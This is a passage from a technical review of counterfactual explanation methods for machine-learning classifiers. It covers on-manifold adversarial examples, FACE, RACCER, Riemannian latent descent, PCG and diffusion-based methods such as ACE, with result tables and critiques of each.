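For real images they trained a separate generator on each class. A generator that has seen only 8s should draw only 8s, so if the classifier reads one of its pictures as something else, the classifier is wrong. They encoded 2,500 test images and looked for a change $\zeta$ to each code that would cause a misclassification:

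$$\max_\zeta\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3.$$

Here dec is the generator, and $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label. Each code had ten numbers. The attack could change these numbers by at most 0.3 and kept them between −2 and 2.

The attack worked on every dataset, although Stutz and colleagues found these examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. On EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, they compared 667 of these examples with 3,837 ordinary adversarial examples and found that the ordinary ones lay farther from the estimated manifold. The changes also made visual sense. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover in a set of clothing pictures. Some pictures, such as an irregular A and many of the faces, were less convincing because the generators were imperfect.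 The letters in FONTS avoid this problem when the attack uses the known process that created them.

Other researchers had reached similar results with different methods. Zhao, Dua and Singh sampled codes at random near the original. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared this attack, called NAE, with C-CHVAE. Song and colleagues also used generative models to build adversarial examples.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell, while the success of ordinary attacks hardly depended on test error. More training data should therefore make a search in a generator's codes more trustworthy but do little for a search in pixels.

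Any classifier that makes mistakes on its test set has this problem. Schut and colleagues' MNIST classifiers were 98.5% accurate, which means about 150 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The misclassified digits are real, so they would pass any test of realism. If an 8 that the classifier labels as a 3 lies between the original 8 and the nearest true 3, a generator-based search that minimises distance will stop at the misclassified 8. This 8 gets the desired prediction, is close to the original and looks realistic, but it does not show what makes a digit a 3.

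### What remains of the "possible worlds" argument

For ordinary attacks, the evidence from FONTS supports Wachter and colleagues' claim that adversarial images do not describe possible worlds, since those images lie well off the manifold. But whether an image describes a possible world fails as a general test for telling explanations from attacks, because someone could easily write an 8 without its tail, and a pullover without a collar is an ordinary garment. These examples also resemble ordinary members of their class, so they are a stronger objection than Browne and Swift's manipulated images.

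It is still worth requiring counterfactuals to be possible. Schut and colleagues give the example of a house that would sell for $300,000 if its owner rebuilt the garage as 100 small rooms. This suggestion is no use to the owner, but an ensuite bedroom in place of the garage might be.

The misread 8 is useful to a developer looking for mistakes, because the classifier would have labeled the digit a 3 if the writer had left off the tail. But it would be wrong to conclude that the missing tail makes the digit a 3. Loan advice carries the same risk, because an applicant might copy a profile that many real borrowers have and the bank's model approves, then default because the model is wrong about those borrowers.

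A narrower version of the criterion avoids this by requiring a possible case in which the input truly belongs to the target class. This restores the true label, which the original objective left out. One way to supply that label might be to adapt the class-specific generators of Stutz and colleagues, who used a generator for the original class to guarantee that every misclassification was an error. A counterfactual search could instead use a generator trained only on correctly labelled examples of the target class, so whatever it returned would be a 3 unless the generator made a mistake. This requires a generator and enough labelled data for every class, and the nearest true 3 will usually be farther from the original than the misread 8.

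## Constraining the whole path to the counterfactual

A counterfactual can resemble real cases of the target class and still be out of reach from the original input. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary. Many people earn the higher salary, but he may need to gain skills first, and comparing his present profile with the suggested one does not show that step. The path that Laugel and colleagues required does not solve this problem, because it connects the counterfactual to a training example rather than to the applicant.

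### Shortest paths through dense data

FACE looks for a chain of real cases that leads from the applicant to an approved one. It treats every training case as a point in a graph and joins two points if they are no more than $\epsilon$ apart. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' experiments, the cost of an edge is

$$w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\,\|x_i-x_j\|_2,$$

where $\hat p$ estimates how densely the data lie at the midpoint of the edge. A long edge costs more than a short one, and an edge across an empty region costs more than one through a crowd. The user then sets a minimum predicted probability for the target class and a minimum density. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, finds the cheapest route to each training case that meets both.

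A five-point graph shows how this changes the answer. X is the applicant, and the table gives each person's training and income relative to hers.

| Person | Extra training (years) | Extra income (£10,000s) | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| P | 2 | 0 | Refused |
| Q | 2 | 2 | Refused |
| C | 0 | 3 | Approved |
| D | 2 | 4 | Approved |

By L2 distance, C is the nearest approved person, at 3 against about 4.5 for D. Suppose that C belongs to a sizeable group who earn well without training because their families own businesses, so C is a realistic profile. Hardly anyone lies between X and that group, though. With $\epsilon$ at 3, seven of the ten possible edges remain:

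| Edge | Distance | Density at midpoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–P | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| P–Q | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Q–D | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| X–Q | 2.8 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| Q–C | 2.2 | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| C–D | 2.2 | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| X–C | 3.0 | 0.02 | 11.7 |

Starting from X, the algorithm reaches P with a weighted path length of 1.4, then Q through P at 2.8, then D through Q at 4.2. The shortest weighted path to C also goes through P and Q and has a length of 9.5. FACE therefore returns D, along with a plan to train for two years and then raise the income in two stages.

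A user can also delete edges that describe impossible or unwanted changes, such as becoming younger or changing jobs. The published pseudocode drops an edge only if it is too long and the change is allowed. Presumably it should drop any edge that is too long or describes a forbidden change. Dijkstra's algorithm also requires nonnegative edge weights, but $-\log\hat p$ is negative wherever the estimated density exceeds 1, which can happen with an ordinary estimate. Rescaling the density fixes this, but it adds a constant to the weight per unit of distance, which can change which path has the lowest total weight.

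Because the formula checks density only at the midpoint, a long edge can cross a low-density gap. If $\epsilon$ were 5 and a small cluster of people sat halfway between X and D, with a density of 0.5, the direct edge would have a weight of 3.1, less than the total for the route through P and Q. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) checks density all along the line between two points. The strict version requires every point on the line to pass a threshold, and a looser one requires only the average to pass. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) integrates the negative log-likelihood along the path.

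*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a widely available implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of cases, so its users work with a sample of the data. Sampling can remove the intermediate cases that a path depends on. If Q is missing from the graph above, the path with the lowest total weight to any approved person is the direct edge to C, and FACE returns the profile that it was supposed to avoid.

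Poyiadzi and colleagues offer mostly illustrative evidence. On a toy dataset with two features, they began with strict settings and relaxed them. Joining each point to two neighbours, with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, gave no counterfactual. Four neighbours and 0.35 gave one they considered good, and ten neighbours and 0.80 gave one they considered bad. On MNIST, FACE led from two handwritten zeros through other zeros to an eight. Every image on those paths is a real digit, so none is static, but the class still changes in a single jump from one digit to the next. FACE also selects endpoints by the classifier's prediction, so a zero in the training data that the classifier misclassifies as an eight would qualify. Training cases usually have labels, so a practitioner can easily remove such endpoints.

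### When similar states are many actions apart

Density is only a proxy for whether a person can make the change. Finding many people with profiles between two others shows that the intermediate profiles exist, but not that anyone has moved from one to the next. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test because the possible moves are known. A program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of an environment. A counterfactual is another state in which the agent would choose a different action.

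Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, point out that two states can have similar features and be many actions apart. In Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, two states may differ by one square, but a move on ice sometimes leaves the agent where it was, so crossing that square can take several attempts. Their method, RACCER, searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the present state $x$ to one where the agent chooses the desired action $a'$. It minimises a weighted sum of three penalties,

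$$\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S.$$

$R$ is the number of actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions. $S$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses $a'$ at the end, given that the environment is partly random. The search grows a tree of possible futures for 300 rounds, discards states in which the agent does not choose $a'$, and returns the state with the lowest total.

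Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses an image generator to redraw a state to resemble states where the agent picks the other action. One test used a five-by-five grid where the agent must shoot a dragon and can chop down the trees and walls in its way.

| Result on the dragon game | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of features (higher is closer) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
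| Reachability score (lower is easier) | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| States possible under the rules | 76% | 100% |
| States where the agent picks the desired action | 58% | 100% |
| Requests that produced a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% |

The two methods score equally well on feature similarity, although GANterfactual-RL often added or removed trees, which the agent could not have done. The gap in reachability is less exact than it appears, because Gajcin and Dusparic looked for each GANterfactual-RL state in a tree of futures up to 20 actions deep and gave it the worst score, 1, if it was missing. An average of 0.98 therefore means that the tree rarely contained the state, not that anyone measured a long route to it. RACCER returned nothing for 123 of 500 requests, but in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the requested action, so an empty answer was reasonable.

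In a user study, 121 people saw explanations from one method or the other and then predicted what the agent would do. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, against 70.94% for the other group, a modest but statistically significant difference. RACCER's explanations did not help people choose between two agents with different priorities, and people did not rate them as significantly more actionable.

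RACCER needs access to the environment. The more recent *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), which describes three versions of the method, also notes this. One version, RACCER-Rewind, changes the agent's past actions to find what state the agent would be in now. A bank can't simulate its applicants' lives, so for loans the choice is usually between a density graph and an expert's list of allowed changes.

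### Straight lines between codes

For images, the path is constrained to control where it ends, since a search that moves gradually through realistic images is less likely to end on an adversarial one. No one has to carry out the intermediate steps when, for example, a counterfactual changes a cat into a dog.

The simplest path is a straight line between two of a generator's codes. If the original picture has code $z_0$ and a picture of the target class has code $z_1$, the path consists of the codes $(1-t)z_0+tz_1$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. A generator bends and stretches the code space when it turns codes into pictures, so a straight line between codes can be an indirect path between pictures. The pictures along it may change unevenly or look unrealistic. When Zaher and colleagues drew such lines between animal photographs, the pictures in the middle had an ambiguous class, warped shapes and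 damaged textures.

Differential geometry provides a way to measure distance between codes by what happens to the pictures. Let $g$ now be the generator, $J$ its matrix of pixel responses as before, and $G$ a local rule for measuring changes to a picture. A small step $\delta z$ then has the squared length

$$\delta z^\top\,(J^\top G J)\,\delta z.$$

The matrix $J^\top GJ$ is called the pullback metric because it pulls the rule for pictures back into code space. It varies from place to place because $J$ does. A geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest under this metric.

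For example, take a code of two numbers and a picture of three pixels. Raising the first number by 0.1 raises one pixel by 0.1. Raising the second by 0.1 raises the other two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4, which is an L2 change of 0.5. If $G$ measures plain pixel distance, then

$$J^\top GJ=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&25\end{bmatrix},$$

and the second step is five times as long as the first, although both have length 0.1 in the code. Now suppose that $G$ measures distance in a network's features, and that these features respond ten times as strongly to the first pixel as to the others. The top-left entry becomes 100, the first step has a length of 1, and the second still has a length of 0.5. The order has reversed. Choosing $G$ is therefore the same problem as choosing a distance measure, with the same opportunities for a search to exploit it.

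### Riemannian descent

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use the pullback metric to steer gradient descent. (Riemannian geometry is the study of spaces where the rule for distance varies from point to point.) Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which outputs an average $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ for each code. With plain L2 distance between outputs, the metric is

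$$M(z)=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

They construct $\sigma$ so that it rises steeply away from the codes of the training data, and this makes it expensive to leave the region that those codes cover. Each step divides the gradient of the prediction loss $\ell$ by the metric and then sets the step to a fixed length $\eta$:

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell.$$

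This version is called RSGD. A second version, RSGD-C, measures distance in the last layer of the classifier being explained. Pegios and colleagues expect this measure to give small distances where the predicted class is constant and large distances near the decision boundary.

The uncertainty term matters more than it may seem to. Without it, the change to the picture before rescaling is

$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\nabla_x\ell,$$

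which is the part of the pixel gradient that lies along directions the generator can produce. The generator's scaling cancels out. This helps with the small lesion from the previous section, which plain descent in code space would have almost ignored. But the same scaling was what suppressed unrealistic changes in the 10,000-pixel portrait. With a normalizing flow, which can produce any picture, the step would be the pixel gradient itself, and nearly all of it would again lie outside the data. Riemannian descent with pixel distance therefore relies on a generator that cannot draw most unrealistic pictures, or on the uncertainty term.

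To test the term, Pegios and colleagues built a curved surface of points with a hole in the middle. Descent in the codes of a normalizing flow went through the hole, while RSGD went around it. They then generated counterfactuals for two tables of personal data, Adult (which they reduced to 13 features) and Give Me Some Credit (10 features). The results below are for 100 steps without a separate penalty for distance from the original.

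| Data | Search | Distance to nearest training case | L2 distance from original | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Plain latent descent | 0.33 | 2.58 | 99% |
| | RSGD | 0.06 | 0.79 | 96% |
| | RSGD-C | 0.07 | 0.73 | 95% |
| Credit | Plain latent descent | 0.026 | 0.75 | 100% |
| | RSGD | 0.021 | 0.55 | 92% |
| | RSGD-C | 0.020 | 0.49 | 90% |

The improvement is large on Adult and small on the credit data. Some of it comes from the Riemannian searches moving less. They also ended with less confident predictions, and after 50 steps on Adult they had flipped only about 70% of cases. Pegios and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal confidence, and on Adult the Riemannian results were still closer to the data. But their realism score uses the nearest training case of either class, so a profile typical of low earners would score well even if the classifier labelled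 it a high earner.

These results all concern tabular data and codes of only five numbers. Pegios and colleagues warn that existing methods for estimating the generator's uncertainty work only in low dimensions, and that computing the matrices takes a lot of processing for complex generators.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues moved the idea to photographs and changed both the rule for distance and the search. Their method, PCG, short for Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, uses four networks: the classifier under explanation, an image generator, an encoder that finds codes for real photographs, and a robust network that defines distance. The robust network is a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which other researchers had trained to resist changes of L2 size up to 3. Zaher and colleagues chose it because such networks tend to respond to features that people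 notice too. They combine five of its layers into one rule for pictures:

$$G_R(x)=\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\,J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x).$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $k$, and $J_{h_k}$ describes how they change with each pixel. Dividing by the number of activations, $N_k$, stops the largest layer from dominating.

PCG optimises a whole path of codes, $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_T$, instead of a single code. The quantity it keeps low is the path's energy,

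$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{1}{N_k}\left\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\right\|_2^2.$$

The formula compares the robust features of neighbouring pictures and adds up the squared differences. Squaring gives paths with even steps a lower energy. If ten steps cover a total feature distance of 1 and each covers 0.1, the energy is 0.5. If nine of them cover 0.01 each and one covers 0.91, the energy is about 4.1. A path that changes class in one jump therefore has about eight times as much energy.

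The procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the original photograph as $z_0$ and any real photograph of the target class as $z_T$. Fill in the codes between them along a straight line.
2. In the first phase, hold both ends fixed and adjust the intermediate codes for 200 steps to lower the energy. The result approximates a geodesic between the two photographs.
3. In the second phase, release $z_T$ and minimise $E+\lambda\,\ell(f(g(z_T)),y')$ for 300 steps. The loss applies only to the endpoint, while the energy pulls the whole path towards the original.
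4. Start the second phase with $\lambda$ at 0.0001 and multiply it by 5 every 50 steps, so that it ends at about 0.31. Early steps mostly shape the path, and later ones put more weight on the prediction.
5. At the same intervals, re-anchor the path. Among its points that the classifier already assigns to the target class, find the one closest to the original, make it the new endpoint, and insert midpoints to restore the number of codes.

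The second phase's objective is closer to that of Wachter and colleagues than it looks. For fixed endpoints, the lowest possible path energy is half the squared geodesic distance between them, so the objective amounts to a squared distance plus a weighted prediction loss. It still has no term for the true class. Re-anchoring also depends on the classifier, so a picture on the path that still shows a cat can become the new endpoint if the classifier labels it a dog. Protection against this has to come from the robust distance and from starting the search at a real dog image and working back towards the cat.

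### Results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues took their animal photographs from AFHQ, a dataset of cats, dogs and wild animals. They compared PCG with REVISE, RSGD, RSGD-C and the distance-free descent of Dombrowski and colleagues.

To check whether a counterfactual had really entered the target class, they devised a score called the semantic margin. It uses a robust network that took no part in the search. In that network's features, they find the 16 training images of the target class nearest to the counterfactual and the 16 nearest images of other classes, and compute

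$$m=\bar d_{\text{other}}-\bar d_{\text{target}},$$

where each $\bar d$ is the average distance to one group. A positive margin means that the counterfactual lies closer to real examples of the target class than to the others.

| Method | Pixel L2 distance | Robust-feature distance | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Distance-free descent | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 | 92% |
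| RSGD | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE exploits the two metrics it optimises. Its images are the closest to the originals in pixels and change the prediction most often, so a practitioner who looked only at those two columns would choose it over PCG. But its semantic margin is the worst of the five. The margin is negative, which means that on average the "dogs" it makes from cats remain closer to real images of other classes than to real dogs.

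A faint pattern that nobody can see should barely affect a robust network, so REVISE's robust-feature distance of 2.70 suggests that its pictures contain changes of another kind. LPIPS distances from the original, which use ordinary features, support this, at 0.85 for REVISE and 0.24 for PCG. REVISE appears to produce visible alterations that are small in pixels and do not turn the cat into a dog. But a small robust distance does not show success either, since an unaltered cat would score zero. Zaher and colleagues also calculate this distance from the network's response at the original image and extrapolate it over the whole change, which is a rough approximation for a change as large as cat to dog. The margin is therefore better evidence of the image's class.

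RSGD and RSGD-C have margins close to zero, so their images lie between the classes. Zaher and colleagues describe many of these as adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. When the searches did reach the target class, they sometimes also visibly changed the animal's pose and structure.

Pixel and robust distances also rank REVISE and PCG in opposite orders on human faces and plant leaves. REVISE has smaller pixel distances than PCG (0.32 against 0.72 on faces and 0.38 against 0.56 on leaves) but larger robust distances (2.78 against 0.22 on faces and 2.87 against 0.20 on leaves). Zaher and colleagues give semantic margins only for the animals.

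They also compared two paths between the same endpoints. The average LPIPS step between neighbouring pictures was 0.07 on PCG's path and 0.51 on a straight line between the codes. PCG's endpoints are about 0.24 from the originals by the same measure, so a typical step on the straight line would be larger than the whole distance between the two pictures. If the figures are right, the straight path leaves the neighbourhood of both pictures and then returns.

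### Prediction weight, starting image and cost

As the path shrinks towards the original, the endpoint may leave the target class. Zaher and colleagues measured how often it stayed in that class under different settings of $\lambda$. In the table, FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real pictures of the target class, and lower values indicate more realistic pictures.

| Setting of λ | LPIPS distance from original | FID | Endpoint still in target class |
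|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.0001 | 0.05 | 11.8 | 37% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.1 | 68% |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.42 | 7.8 | 81% |
| Fixed at 4 | 0.51 | 7.4 | 87% |
| Rising from 0.0001 | 0.21 | 8.4 | 95% |
| Rising from 0.01 | 0.51 | 7.5 | 97% |

With a fixed weight, the closest results are the least realistic, so the trade-off between closeness and realism remains even with a robust distance. The rising schedule keeps far more endpoints in the target class than a fixed weight does at a similar distance. The distance and FID columns cover only the examples that stayed in the target class under every setting, which are at most 37% of all examples and probably the easier ones.

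The choice of starting image has a limited effect. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times per input, each time starting from a different image of the target class. For cats turned into dogs, the 15 results differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do. For bald people given hair, the figure was about a third.

PCG takes 3.4 minutes and 23.4 GB of memory to generate one counterfactual of 512 by 512 pixels with a 10-step path on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Distance-free descent takes 1.6 minutes. RSGD takes 5.7 minutes because it solves a system of equations involving the metric at every step, whereas PCG only compares features. Paths of three or five steps made coarse jumps. Paths longer than ten steps were only slightly smoother, and one of 25 steps took 10.9 minutes. A new dataset also requires a generator, which took Zaher and colleagues about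 140 GPU-hours to train.

### How far to trust the comparison

Zaher and colleagues wrote their own versions of RSGD and RSGD-C. They say the original code was written for tabular data and is not public, although Pegios and colleagues' paper links to it. Because the generator they used outputs no uncertainty, their versions leave out the term that penalizes straying from the data. The poor results are therefore evidence against pixel and classifier-feature distances in a powerful image generator, but they are not a fair test of everything Pegios and colleagues proposed. The comparison was otherwise careful. Every method used the same generator, encoder and number of steps, and each baseline used the best of several step sizes.

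The semantic margin has the same weakness as the robust distance, since both come from a network like the one PCG uses in its search. Each method tends to look best by its own measure. One of the paper's scores measures how much of a change lies along directions that the generator can produce. With pixel distance, RSGD scores 0.82 and PCG 0.65, but with robust features, PCG scores 0.91 and RSGD 0.21. PCG's advantage doesn't depend entirely on robust features, because it also leads by smaller gaps on ordinary FID (8.3, against 12.7 for RSGD-C) and ordinary LPIPS (0.24 against 0.59).

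The paper reports inconsistent figures for PCG. The main results give a semantic margin of 0.74 and a score of 9.1 on a robust version of FID. A later table that varies the layers gives 0.42 and 7.1 for what appears to be the same default setting, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even 0.42 is well above the best baseline's 0.05, so PCG still ranks first, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The paper also gives no margin for real dogs or unaltered cats against which to judge either figure.

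It is also unclear which part of PCG accounts for its advantage over the baselines. Zaher and colleagues varied the robust network and its layers, and every version beat the baselines. They compared robust with ordinary features only for paths between two fixed photographs, and the evidence from that comparison is a set of pictures. Running the full search with ordinary features from the same starting photographs would show how much the robust distance contributes beyond the path and the real example at its end.

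Zaher and colleagues limit their claims to searches through the codes of a fixed generator, for ordinary image classifiers. PCG cannot repair a bad generator, and they leave diffusion models, which are now common, to future work. Their robust network was trained on everyday photographs and resists only small changes to pictures like those. This is one reason to use a path, which divides a large change into steps small enough for the network to measure. The distance becomes less trustworthy on paths with too few points and on very different images, which could include medical scans.

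Zaher and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. They judged PCG's pictures meaningful and the other methods' pictures adversarial based on their own reading of the examples and on scores from neural networks. They report no study that asked people, without telling them which method made each picture, whether they saw a dog or whether the change helped them predict what the classifier would do next.

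## Correcting the classifier's gradients or retraining the classifier

The methods so far use the classifier's gradient unchanged and limit where the search can go. Other methods change the gradient itself, because the part of it that points away from the data leads the search towards adversarial examples. A generator can filter this part out or use the gradient of another model in which it is smaller. The classifier's owner can also retrain the classifier to shrink this part.

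### Why robust models have readable gradients

A robust model's gradient, displayed as a picture, tends to pick out the object in a photograph, while an ordinary model's does not. Following a robust model's gradient for many steps can produce crude images of a chosen class, although the model was trained only to classify. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that this happens because robust models respond less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it.

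They define two quantities. One compares how much the output varies under random noise that points off the manifold with how much it varies under noise in all directions. The other is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For very small, normally distributed noise $u$, the two are equal:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

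The proof treats the model as linear near $x$, so a small change $u$ moves the output by $\nabla f\cdot u$. The average square of $\nabla f\cdot u$ is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. The same holds for the off-manifold parts, and the variance cancels.

In the 10,000-pixel portrait example, the part of the gradient inside the data has length 0.1 and the part outside has length 0.995, so both ratios are 0.99. If robust training cuts the outside part to 0.01 and leaves the inside part unchanged, the ratios fall to about 0.01, and the nearest input that changes the prediction moves from a distance of 1 to about 9.95. Almost all of that change now lies in directions in which real portraits vary, and plain gradient descent on pixels would find it without a generator.

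The usual robust training methods penalise sensitivity in every direction equally, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss makes their effect selective. The model has to respond to variation among real images in order to classify them, so the loss counteracts the penalty only in the directions in which real images vary. They offer this as a hypothesis and report that results from three kinds of robust training support it: penalising the gradient's length, averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input, and training on adversarial examples. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, 2023) also reports that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the data manifold.

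More robustness is not always better. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and in how readable the gradients are. They judge readability by how closely a gradient resembles a generative model's gradient, as a proxy for asking people.

A gradient on the data manifold can still highlight irrelevant features, such as the background of a photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about its class, from the distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of every class, highlight only the signal. In photographs of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the signal is the animal. The distinction disappears when backgrounds are informative, as they often are in datasets with many varied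 classes. A trained classifier also falls short of the ideal, so a robust model can still have adversarial examples on the manifold.

### Borrowing a robust model's gradient

Augustin, Meinke and Hein used this property for counterfactuals in 2020. Altmeyer and colleagues summarise that work as showing that more robust models tend to give more meaningful counterfactuals. In 2022, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues generated sparse counterfactuals by searching directly in pixel space. Both approaches need a robust classifier, but most classifiers in use are not robust. Robust training also tends to lower accuracy, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, consider a particular problem in medicine.

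For ordinary classifiers, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues introduced DVCE, also in 2022. It steers a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. At each step, DVCE compares the direction of the classifier's gradient with that of a separate robust model's gradient. If the angle between them is too large, a geometric operation called cone projection brings them closer together.

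The cone's angle and the choice of gradient at its centre determine how much of the result comes from the classifier being explained. Two unrelated gradients in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, so with a 30-degree cone, the model at the centre supplies three-quarters of the squared length of the combined direction and the other model supplies a quarter. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, say that the robust model dominates when the two disagree strongly, and object that such a helper can obscure the contribution of the classifier being explained.

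### ACE: attacking through a diffusion model

Jeanneret and colleagues avoid the helper by placing a filter in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, short for Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations, runs an ordinary adversarial attack through a diffusion model:

1. Take the current image $x'$, which starts as a copy of the original, and add a limited amount of noise to it.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. The result, $F(x')$, keeps the layout of the image but loses most fine, unnatural patterns.
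3. Give $F(x')$ to the classifier and compute the loss for the desired class, plus a penalty on the distance between $x'$ and the original.
4. Compute the gradient of this total through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust $x'$. Repeat steps 1 to 4 fifty times to obtain a "pre-explanation".
5. Mark the regions where the pre-explanation differs most from the original.
6. Add noise to the pre-explanation and denoise it once more, pasting in an equally noisy copy of the original outside the marked regions at every step. Only the marked regions differ in the final image.

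The objective in steps 3 and 4 is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(F(x')),y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

Apart from the filter $F$, this is the usual counterfactual objective. The gradient passes back through $F$, so it does little to push the attack toward faint patterns that the diffusion model would erase. Adding such a pattern to $x'$ hardly changes the classifier's input.

The portrait example shows why the final pass is also needed. If the filter leaves realistic changes alone and shrinks all others to a tenth, the gradient that reaches $x'$ has a realistic part of length 0.1 and an unrealistic part of about the same length. A step along it is therefore still half adversarial by squared length. (This calculation ignores the fact that ACE's attack uses only the signs of the gradient.) If the last pass filters the image in the same way, it shrinks the unrealistic part to about 0.01, a tenth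 of the realistic part. Jeanneret and colleagues found that pre-explanations can contain unnatural artefacts, which the refinement removes.

They compared ACE with DiME, their own earlier method, which uses the classifier to guide the denoising itself. The table covers two sets of celebrity portraits and uses the version of ACE with an L1 penalty. FID here compares the counterfactuals with the originals, while split FID compares them with different photographs so that unchanged pixels do not improve the score. Lower is better for both.

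| Data and attribute | Method | FID | Split FID | Face similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | DiME | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.73 |
| | ACE | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| CelebA HQ, smile | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 |
| | ACE | 3.2 | 20.2 | 0.89 |
| CelebA HQ, age | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 | 0.66 |
| | ACE | 5.3 | 21.7 | 0.81 |

ACE leads throughout, but ordinary FID exaggerates its advantage because much of the apparent gain in realism comes from leaving most of the photograph unchanged. On CelebA HQ smiles, ordinary FID falls by more than 80%, while split FID falls by about a quarter.

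ACE changed the prediction in at least 95% of cases on faces and traffic scenes. It was less reliable on ImageNet photographs, where Jeanneret and colleagues tried three pairs of similar classes. With the L1 penalty, it changed the prediction in 47% of cases between zebras and sorrel horses, 77% between cheetahs and cougars and 85% between Egyptian and Persian cats. An L2 penalty raised these rates to 81%, 95% and 97%.

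They also tested two of its findings on real people. Many counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone with and without a frown, and the classifier's label changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier confused high cheekbones with smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are single demonstrations, but they check the explanation outside the diffusion model, which few papers on visual counterfactuals attempt.

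*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) adapts ACE to models that predict a number, such as a person's age. The user picks a target value, and the search stops when the prediction is within 0.05 of it. Ha and Bender had to drop the distance penalty because it kept the search from moving the prediction far enough. How close the counterfactual stays to the original image then depends on the filter, the early stop and the final refinement.

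### What the later diffusion methods change

Luu and colleagues' method, ECED, chooses the region to edit before the attack begins. It makes a heat map of the pixels that supported the original label and allows changes only where the map exceeds a threshold. It then edits the codes of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the chosen region. Unless the masked gradient is zero everywhere, it lies within 90 degrees of the full gradient, so a small enough descent step still lowers the loss.

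The comparison on ImageNet, with ACE's L2 version, is as follows.

| Classes | ACE: flip rate | FID | DVCE: flip rate | FID | ECED: flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 81% | 67.7 | 83% | 124.9 | 98.5% | 63.1 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 95% | 74.1 | 100% | 122.3 | 100% | 47.0 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 97% | 107.3 | 100% | 163.2 | 100% | 44.3 |

ACE and ECED explain the same type of network here, but DVCE explains a different type, so its columns are not strictly comparable. ECED takes about 150 seconds per image, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE.

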